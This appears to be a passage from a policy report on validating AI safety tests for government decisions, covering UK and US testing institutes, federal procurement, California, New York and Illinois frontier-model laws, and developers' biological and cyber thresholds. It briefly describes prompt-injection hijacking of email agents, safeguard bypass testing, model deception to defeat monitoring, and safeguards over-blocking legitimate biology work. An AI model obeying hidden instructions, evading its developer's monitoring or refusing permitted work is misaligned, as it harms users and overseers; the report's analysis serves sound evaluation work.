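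According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and none found by CAISI, its American counterpart. Transformer takes this as a sign that the British are better at the work. UK AISI does have more money and staff, but CAISI's results are confidential by agreement, so any vulnerabilities it found may have gone unpublished. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as finding vulnerabilities and helping to fix them. Government testing therefore seems to affect decisions about fixing safeguards most often, and these are smaller decisions than whether to release a model.

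A developer can also decline the test. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before its release on 1 September, although comparable American organisations were given access. The Next Web, which relayed the report, had not verified it, and Anthropic has not publicly explained the decision. In June the company had promised to give the US government early access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help with the testing, but those commitments do not include holding back a model that does badly in the tests.

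### Changes at the American centre

Anyone who relies on an institute's test result has to trust the institute to report it honestly. Honest reporting became harder to take for granted at the American centre in 2026.

In April the White House removed the centre's director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months, and SC Media, citing CyberScoop, reported that NIST's director would fill in.

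On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story. Three weeks later, Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the centre publish again, in a letter his office released with *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026).

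The pause was partial. NIST lists later items on GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models released after the reported order, as well as draft guidance on evaluation. The centre has apparently stopped publishing results on American models, which would matter most for qualification. Without those results, outsiders cannot check whether the centre's tests predicted anything about the models that companies were deciding whether to release.

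A second dispute was over who should test new models first. On 25 September, Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relayed a report that the administration wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared new models with partners. In *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, Stan (2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

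If the request had stood, it would have removed a useful check, because two institutes that run the same test separately can learn how much the result depends on who runs it.

The following day The Information reported that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the science policy office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

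In November the Associated Press gave a slightly different account, citing two former government officials who said the centre's officials had been asked to answer informally to a White House office. According to the story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Some critics fear that the White House could have findings changed or toned down to suit the industry. Others think that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

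Both could happen. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a result, but an outsider would be unlikely to notice if someone had. Qualification would fix the tasks, number of attempts and scoring rule on record, so a change of wording would not be enough to turn a bad result into a good one. Officials could still withhold the result, so a qualified test would also need a rule about who receives the score and when.

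### Testing for federal purchasing

The American centre also has a role in procurement, a decision the government does make. On 18 March it announced an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies. The GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and adopt AI models. In a statement about the platform's evaluation tools, the GSA says staff can explore models "prior to making procurement decisions".

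Under the agreement, the centre helps develop methods for measuring a model's performance, security and functionality in the work agencies do. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) promises guidelines for "pre-deployment assessments" and tools for tracking how models perform afterwards. Deployment here means an agency starting to use a model, perhaps months after its developer released it publicly.

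That difference makes it much easier to qualify an evaluation for purchasing decisions than for release decisions. An agency either buys a model or doesn't, an identifiable official signs the contract, and the seller cannot overrule a refusal. For a release, the developer receives the advice and decides whether to follow it.

The DeepSeek evaluation already includes a cost comparison, which a purchaser would want. DeepSeek's model was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher. The comparison counts only tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the cost of failures, which an agency would need to include if its staff must redo the failed work.

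Agent hijacking may be a better subject for a first qualified test. An agent that reads email can obey instructions hidden in a message, such as an order to forward confidential files. CAISI built a simulated office suite with thousands of realistic files to see how often this happens. It warns in its slides that security benchmarks often overestimate how well models resist attackers who adapt, and it has written software that searches for more effective attacks.

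An agency would need many attempts before it could trust a good score. Suppose it wants to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of attacks succeed. If the attempts are independent, it needs $n$ of them without a single success, where

$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge 299.$$

Even 299 failed attacks would provide little evidence if all were variations on one weak idea, so the statement for such a test should cover how testers produce the attacks.

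The memorandum does not oblige agencies to reject a model that tests badly. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed a much stronger policy. GDN Online reported that the group's letter urged the administration to screen new frontier models for cyberattack and weapons capabilities, and to deny government contracts to companies that fail. This would give a safety test consequences without a licensing law. But it would mix two questions, because a purchaser wants to know how the model behaves with its safeguards on, while testers measure dangerous capabilities with the safeguards off. An agency that defends networks might also want the most capable hacking model it can get. If contracts depend on such a review, the review should have a separate test and its own statement.

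### Context-of-use statements for release advice and purchasing

For release advice, the evidence points towards a test of safeguards:

A developer may rely on results from the current version of a named safeguard test when deciding whether to strengthen a model's protections against cyber misuse before release. Testers from a government institute use specified tools for a specified number of hours to try to get the protected model to complete a fixed set of harmful tasks. The set includes only tasks that a named group of widely available models cannot complete. Each task the protected model completes is evidence that its protections need work. If it completes none, a bypass may still exist, and the test does not determine whether the model should be released.

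The third sentence is there because of Fable 5. It stops testers from counting a bypass that gives an attacker no more than existing tools do.

A purchasing statement could be simpler:

> A federal agency may rely on results from the current version of a named hijacking test when it decides whether to buy an AI model for office work through USAi. Testers run the model as an agent, with its normal safeguards and the email and file tools it would have in use. They adapt the attacks to that model and measure how often hidden instructions lead it to take a harmful action. A rate below a stated limit supports buying the model, and a rate above it supports rejection. The test does not measure how well the model does the agency's work.

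Each statement has a named decision-maker. An agency could announce that it will accept the test from every seller, whereas a developer would only be making that promise to itself. Qualifying the safeguard test would therefore be worthwhile mainly if the government also agreed to accept the result, so that a company with a good score was less likely to face another order like the one in June.

Release advice has no fixed consequence. A developer can respond to a bad result with a repair, a delay or no change, so it is difficult to say how accurate the test has to be. The possible losses are easier to describe for a purchase. A seller may lose a contract over a false alarm, or an agency may expose its files because the test missed a weakness. For the hijacking rate to decide the purchase, however, the agency would have to write the limit into its requirements before seeing the bids.

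Either test would be used often. The American centre had done more than 40 evaluations by May, although surely not all of them concerned safeguards. The number of purchasing decisions grows with both the number of agencies and the number of models, and a shared platform lets agencies use one set of results.

Tests used for purchasing decisions are easier to validate than safeguard tests done before release. The agency keeps using the model after the test, so it can compare the score with how often real attacks succeed, provided it notices those attacks. A pre-release safeguard test has to be checked against a proxy, such as how long outside researchers take to find a serious bypass after release.

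Both institutes can replace tasks without new legislation. They would need to do so often for the safeguard test, because each new generation of freely available models makes some of the harmful tasks irrelevant. An agency has less freedom during a purchase, because it would be unfair to change the test after some sellers have taken it. It could use the same version throughout each round of bidding and update it between rounds.

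## State frontier-model laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest developers by law to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. These duties are binding, unlike advice from a government institute. None of these laws requires a model to pass a test, and no state official approves a model before its release. Bills in Congress could still override these state laws.

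### Which developers the laws cover, and what they owe

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. A "large frontier developer" is a company that trains such models and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The amended New York act (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same two thresholds.

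The three laws also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight;
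- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Each large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages the risks of using its own models internally. By the time it releases a model, the company must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results. The laws let the company choose its tests. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, describes SB 53 as a flexible framework that companies can fill in as they establish best practices.

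| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
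| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

All three states require developers to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, which apply only to large developers. Smaller companies that train frontier models must also report incidents and avoid misleading statements, so a well-funded company with little revenue could break those rules without facing these penalties. Even for a large developer, $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, whereas fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3%.

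New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The codified *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on 1 January 2027.

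The governor of Illinois signed the state's law, the third of its kind, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further than the other two by requiring an annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three laws similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice.

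The disclosure statement required in New York and Illinois is the closest thing to a licence in any of the three states' laws. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current statement on file. But the items the acts list for it are the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, none of which depend on a test score.

### Redefining which models count

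The compute threshold is an obvious place where a capability test might have a role. After vetoing a stricter bill, Governor Gavin Newsom asked for expert advice on governing AI. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools" and recommends that policymakers be able to change the metric a threshold uses as well as its value.

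Compute can be an imperfect way to identify frontier models. The report's own examples of such models include R1, which DeepSeek built on its V3 model. Training V3 took about a thirtieth of the compute in California's threshold, and the extra training for R1 is very unlikely to have made up the difference.

The problem should get worse over time. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* notes that algorithmic efficiency has often doubled every 16 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would, four years later, take only

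$$\frac{10^{26}}{2^{48/16}} = 1.25 \times 10^{25}.$$

A model built with an eighth of the compute could then match the ones legislators had in mind, and the law would not cover it.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to SB 53's definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, only the Legislature can adopt them, though earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General do so. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of the Attorney General's power among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The European Commission can designate an individual capable model that falls below the EU's threshold, but no California official has a similar power.

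The department must also consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will cover them, how simple the rule is, and whether outsiders can verify who is covered. A compute threshold is more predictable and simpler than a capability test, so a test is unlikely to replace it, but a test could help the department check whether the threshold is in the right place. The department could run the same tasks on models trained with just over and just under 10^26 operations. If several models below the threshold did as well as those above it, that would be good evidence for moving it. One careful study a year would be enough for this, so formally qualifying the test would probably not be worthwhile.

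*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lists several choices that are still open. They include which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through information about incidents.

### Whether a developer followed its own framework

An attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework. How much a test result matters then depends on what the company promised. If its framework promises to withhold any model that solves more than half of a named set of tasks, releasing one that solves 60% is a clear breach, even if the tasks are poor. If the framework only promises "appropriate evaluations", almost any test would satisfy it.

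The penalty gives companies a reason to write vague promises, because precise ones are easier to break. New York's act may help a little because, unlike California's, it requires developers to describe their approach "in detail". Its effect will depend largely on how much detail the attorneys general insist on.

A qualified test could make precise promises less risky, because a company would know in advance which procedure officials accept. Companies could include the test in their frameworks without a new law, since all three states already require a framework to describe how the company approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". A company could presumably answer that it does not use a particular test, but it would have to say so publicly. If it did promise to use the test, an attorney general would face the fairly simple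 question of whether the company ran it as specified and acted on the result as promised.

### Misleading statements about catastrophic risk

The three laws also forbid "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The quality of a test matters more directly for this rule than for the duty to follow a framework.

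A developer might state that its model cannot carry out a cyberattack on its own after testing it with one attempt per task and no software tools. That statement could mislead readers about what the model can do even if the developer reported the test result accurately. To win a case, an attorney general would need to show what a better test would have found. The developer could respond that experts disagree about methods and that its choice was reasonable.

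A qualified test would leave much less to argue about. A company that ran it properly and reported the score would have good evidence that it acted reasonably, and one that relied on a weaker test would have to explain why.

The test would have to fit the legal definitions. Cyberattacks count only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so a test of how well a model assists a human hacker would measure the wrong thing. For weapons, the laws exclude information that is publicly accessible in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model", so the right comparison is with people who have textbooks and a search engine. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that eight other models could produce the same exploit. A similar argument about weapons information would not meet this exclusion, because those sources would also be AI models.

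### Reports on models used inside the company

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries can include models that the company never releases. The 30-day access period under Executive Order 14409 does not cover those models.

A common test would make the summaries more useful, because officials could track the same measurement each quarter. The most relevant test would probably measure whether a model can get around its developer's monitoring, a risk that the frameworks must address specifically. But tests for loss of control are still at an early stage, and none of the laws specifies what an official should do about a bad result. New York's office can pass the summaries to other government bodies, while SB 53 expressly provides for sharing only incident and whistleblower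 reports. The summaries therefore don't meet the second of the six conditions, which requires a consequence.

A test might be more useful for sorting incidents. One of the four kinds of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", so a bad score on a deception test is not itself an incident. But after a real case of deception, testers could try to reproduce the behaviour and measure how often it occurs, which would help officials decide how urgent the case is.

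### The Illinois audit

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that California has no systematic way to verify compliance. It predicts that enforcement will depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators dropped that requirement.

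Illinois's law partly addresses the objection. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to expertise in frontier model safety and cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays the auditor's fee but cannot make it depend on the findings. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

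The auditor mainly checks whether the company has "substantially complied" with the law. A company that promised a weak test and ran it faithfully could pass. However, the audit also covers the ban on misleading statements, which is in the same part of the act. An auditor could reasonably ask whether the company's published claims about a model are true, and might want to rerun a test to find out. The company might refuse access to the model, because the act grants access to "all materials reasonably necessary" without mentioning the model itself.

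If the auditor does rerun a test, the score will normally differ somewhat from the published one. Suppose each run draws 400 questions at random from a large pool and the model answers about 45% correctly. The calculation used above for the EU code's light-weight benchmarks then gives a standard error of 3.5 percentage points for the difference between two runs, so chance alone will produce a gap of about 7 points or more one time in twenty. Without an agreed margin, one auditor might treat a gap of 6 points as a deviation and another might ignore it. The act tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, but these are unlikely to specify how large a gap matters on a cyber test. A qualified test could include a margin for all auditors to use.

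Audits may become more common elsewhere. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that California has enacted AB 1405 and SB 813, which create a state-recognised system of AI auditing with independent verification organisations. Auditors must register from 1 January 2029, according to De Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws*. SB 53 still does not require an audit. A bill in the New York State Senate proposes that third parties verify whether developers comply with their frameworks.

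### Disclosure first, or better tests first

Supporters of these laws have a good reason for starting with disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues point to the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation and recommend policies that generate evidence. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes disclosure as a source of information for later AI policy, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that disclosure suits a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Singer and colleagues write that acting too early may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks.

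The argument applies well to qualification, because validating a test requires scores from many models and some record of what those models later did, and both are collected under the state laws. But the public will see incidents only in annual reports that combine them and remove the names, so outside researchers won't be able to match an incident to a model's earlier score. The state offices could match them if they have the staff. Serious incidents should also be rare, since three of the four reportable kinds involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so validation from incident reports alone would be very slow.

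The main objection is that disclosures based on different tests are hard to compare. Take a model that solves a task 20% of the time on a single attempt. If its developer allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the figure becomes

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 89\%.$$

Two companies with equally capable models could truthfully publish results of 20% and 89%. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims", which makes the results easier to collect but doesn't make them comparable.

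Both sides have a point, and New York may be able to satisfy both. Its new office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. It could start by requiring every developer to state the tools, number of attempts and scoring method behind each published result. It could then ask them all to report scores on one shared set of tasks. A company might object that a power over reporting does not let the office order new tests, and the act is unclear on this. But if the office succeeded, it would not have to qualify the shared test first, because no penalty would depend on the score. After a few rounds of model releases, the office would have much better evidence for deciding whether to qualify the test. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53, so the Legislature would have to act.

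### A test for checking published claims

The ban on misleading statements offers the most plausible context of use. It is worded almost identically in the three states, and the question it raises is partly a factual one about the model. Cyber capabilities are the best subject to begin with, because they have a better reference standard than most. A statement might read:

> A state attorney general may rely on scores from a named set of cyber tasks when judging whether a large frontier developer made a materially false or misleading claim about its model. This use covers only claims that the model cannot carry out a stated kind of cyberattack without human oversight. Independent testers run the tasks on the model version the claim described, with stated tools and a stated number of attempts. They use the edition of the test that was current when the developer made the claim. A score above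 a stated level supports a finding that the claim was false, but it does not show that the developer acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

The attorney general is a named decision-maker only for the decision to sue. A judge then decides whether the company broke the law, and an attorney general's promise to accept a test does not bind the judge. A legislature would probably have to create a presumption in favour of a qualified test for it to carry the same weight in court. An Illinois auditor could use the same test with fewer complications.

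The penalty is small for companies of this size, but a public accusation of misleading people about catastrophic risk could do them much more harm. The test should therefore rarely contradict a true claim, which is a reason to set its threshold well above the level at which the claim becomes false.

A high score could largely settle whether the company's claim was false, but not whether the company had reasonable grounds for it. The test is also useful only if the company has made a checkable claim. If the company says only that the overall risk is acceptable, no score could show that to be false.

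Lawsuits will presumably be rare, so most of the repeated use would be by developers, who could run the test before each release to make sure that their claims would be defensible in all three states. The reference standard would be the performance of security professionals, as for other cyber tests. Comparison with that standard could not show that a given score makes a billion dollars of damage likely, so the statement covers only claims about capability.

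None of the laws names a specific test, so revising the test would be easy. Preserving the model version that an old claim describes would be harder. The laws require companies to keep the unredacted information behind their published documents for five years, but they don't require companies to keep the model version itself. If a company has deleted that version by the time an attorney general investigates, no one will be able to test it.

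## Developers' own capability thresholds

The European code and the state laws leave developers to decide how capable a model must be before it needs stronger protection. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind define these thresholds in their safety frameworks, which they began publishing before any of those rules applied. All three follow much the same process. The company works out which capabilities a model would need to contribute to a catastrophe, and tests its major new models for them. Senior staff then judge whether a model has reached the threshold. If it has, the company adds safeguards or restricts access.

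### Three thresholds for biological weapons

The table compares thresholds for a model's ability to help people make biological weapons that they could not easily make themselves. The thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). All three also cover chemical weapons, and Google's covers radiological and nuclear weapons too.

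| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the threshold | Non-novel chemical/biological weapons production | High | CBRN uplift level 1 |
| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help achieves | Making or obtaining a potentially catastrophic weapon, and deploying it | Creating a known biological or chemical threat | More expected harm "at severe scale" |
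| Compared with what | No baseline stated | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

A set of questions on laboratory troubleshooting would be relevant to all three thresholds, but the same score could justify different conclusions. Google's threshold covers a trained biologist with little money, but OpenAI's does not. Anthropic's threshold includes deploying the weapon, which a laboratory test does not cover. Google's threshold also depends on expected harm, which depends partly on how many people would try to cause it, and no test of a model can measure that.

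The baselines are easier to reconcile. A trial comparing novices who have an AI model with novices who have no AI at all would come close to both OpenAI's baseline and Google's. One trial could therefore supply a common measurement, but each company would still need its own cut-off and context-of-use statement. Such trials are getting harder to run because ordinary search engines now show AI-written answers.

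Google has a second, lower level for models that create a material risk of "significant but not severe harm". Anthropic and OpenAI each have a higher one. Anthropic's concerns novel weapons, and a model reaches it by replacing one of the few hundred world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to recruit. OpenAI's higher level, called Critical, covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat and models that complete the whole process without people.

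### Cyber thresholds

The companies differ more on cyber thresholds. OpenAI rates a model High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, including by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws. A model reaches Google's threshold if it provides enough "uplift" with high-impact cyber attacks to create additional expected harm at severe scale. The table in Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, although the company tests models' cyber skills and applies cyber safeguards.

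The 32-step network attack that the British and American institutes used on Kimi K3 fits OpenAI's wording well, because the model has to act alone. It would be less useful to Google, because a model might provide uplift by making human hackers many times faster without ever finishing an attack by itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and warns that AI could greatly boost human attackers before it automates anything.

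A distant threshold can also become pressing within a year. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), OpenAI's models' scores on a hacking exercise rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI then began planning as though each new model could reach the High threshold. In August 2026, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities, based on test results and expert assessments.

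If a company acts when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a capability threshold, it needs a test whose low scores are trustworthy. If it acts when it concludes that the model has reached the threshold, it needs trustworthy high scores instead. A context-of-use statement would have to specify which standard applies, because a test can easily be good for one and poor for the other.

### Tests, decision-makers and safeguards

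OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists eight biological and chemical tests for a life-sciences model released in October. (A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and risks.) Some tests cover knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting, while others require the model to make predictions, such as how changes to a protein affect its function. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes a newer test called Bio-Probe, in which the model estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the answers can't have leaked into the training data. However, the sample is small, and OpenAI calls the test exploratory.

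Google runs what it calls early warning evaluations. It sets an "alert threshold" below the capability threshold, which should flag a model that might reach the capability threshold before the next full assessment. When a model sets off the alert, Google assesses how close it is to the capability threshold and plans a response, which can include changing the alert if the model turns out to be far away.

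At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, and leadership accepts or rejects its recommendations under the oversight of a board committee. Google's framework refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

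Developers attach broadly similar safeguards to their thresholds. A model that reaches Anthropic's lower biological threshold gets ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests, exemptions for trusted users, and security against theft of the weights. Anthropic commits to these whatever its competitors do, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks, and at Critical this requirement also covers development. Google recommends a security level and requires a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.

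Google can also consider what other companies have released. If similar models are already available with weak safeguards, it may conclude that its own release adds little risk. The same model with the same score could then be acceptable one month and not another, which limits how far a release decision can rest on any capability test.

The safeguards can also block harmless work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that the company cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false positives, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A test that wrongly puts a model above the threshold therefore does some harm, mostly to people doing legitimate biology.

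### Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Anthropic calls its lower biological threshold CB-1 and its higher one CB-2. When it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026, it treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model explains that its test results differed only modestly from those of Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier, and that several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 had not improved.

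The CB-1 half of this decision was hardly in doubt, because Anthropic had treated Mythos 5 the same way in June. With the cautious phrase "treat as having", Anthropic commits to the safeguards without claiming that anyone has shown the model can take a novice all the way to a weapon.

The harder decision came in November with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had people use the model on two research scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one about rare earths, both apparently harmless stand-ins for weapons work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

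| Evidence | Result | Where judgement came in |
|---|---|---|
| Graders' marks for the teams' reports | No report so far above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Graders chose the marks |
| Estimated time to reproduce the work without the model | 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Nobody did the work without the model |
| Participants' own opinion | 13 of 16 in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said that the task was impossible in 16 hours without it | Self-report |
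| Quality of the model's help | Good at literature review and computation, poor at judging what was new or important | Anthropic decided how much the flaws mattered |

If the teams used all sixteen hours, or two working days, the graders' estimate implies that the model made them about seven times faster, which looks a lot like replacing expertise. But the low feasibility marks suggest that the resulting plans would not have worked, and a model that helps people write bad plans faster does not replace a world-leading specialist. Anthropic gave more weight to the feasibility marks and concluded that the model had not crossed CB-2.

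That conclusion seems reasonable, and Mowshowitz agrees with it but objects to how Anthropic reached it. Mowshowitz describes the assessments as "a function of vibes", in which the company gathers data, sees the numbers go up, and then decides whether they have gone up enough. Nobody outside Anthropic knows what higher number would have crossed the threshold, so a feasibility score of 3 might be far below it or just under it.

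Even with a numerical threshold, it can be unclear whether a developer has met it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research can be met by a doubling in the rate of AI progress. Mowshowitz reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had estimated days before that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly by as much as 3. Anthropic judged that it had not met the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. Research speed and the rate of progress are different quantities, but even if they were the same, a best estimate of 1.9 with a range reaching 3 would not show whether the company was above or below 2.

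The CB-2 decision may also have changed less than its prominence suggests. If a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 across a wider set of uses and to advise policymakers about specific threats. It had already given Opus 5.5 the "expanded biological safeguards" that it uses on Fable. Crossing the threshold might matter more for the Mythos version, which has looser safeguards. Organisations doing biomedical or security work can apply to use that version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

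### A threshold that moved

On 26 May 2026, two weeks before it launched Mythos 5, Anthropic revised the definition of its CB-2 threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the old threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", while the new one covers only models that can substitute for scarce experts. Mowshowitz calls this a weakening, because a model can now help in other ways without crossing it.

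In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than before. It added that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Under the old wording, that finding might well have been enough to cross the threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not crossed CB-2.

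Anthropic may be right that top specialists are the bottleneck for novel weapons, and a threshold that any useful model crosses would serve little purpose. But if the definition changes, the same evidence can lead to a different decision, no matter how good the test is. A qualified test would therefore have to be tied to one version of the threshold, and a company that rewrote the threshold would need to show that the test still measured the right thing.

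### Would the tests catch a sudden jump?

Mowshowitz also doubts that these methods would catch a step change in advance. Someone may eventually find a way around the weaknesses that now hold the models back, and a model that looked modestly better than its predecessor would then turn out to be much more dangerous.

Anthropic judged Opus 5.5 largely by its similarity to Mythos 5.1, which makes this worry more serious. Over a series of such comparisons, small differences between models can add up to a large one, so developers also need to compare each model with a fixed standard.

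Small exercises can miss a jump as well. Suppose a new model enabled one expert team in ten to produce a workable design. Even with sixteen independent teams, the chance that none of them would succeed is

$$0.9^{16} \approx 0.19.$$

Google's alert thresholds leave a margin, which helps when progress is gradual. A jump larger than the margin would still go undetected at first if it came between assessments, for instance because users found a better way to combine the model with laboratory software. More frequent testing would detect such a jump sooner, but no test of today's model can rule out gains from techniques that nobody has invented yet.

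SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation of OpenAI's latest model, found mixed changes in biological capability but no such jump. Its most important finding was that, with the separate classifiers switched off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio had access from 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

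### Do the tests predict real harm?

The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices in a real laboratory attempted tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. One group could use the AI models of the time, and the other had only the internet.

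In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference of about one person. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the internet group, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The team concluded that the models gave a modest benefit at most.

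So few people finished that the trial could not exclude a larger effect. With groups of 77 and 76, the rough margin of error on the difference in completion is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.052 \times 0.948}{77} + \frac{0.066 \times 0.934}{76}} \approx 0.075,$$

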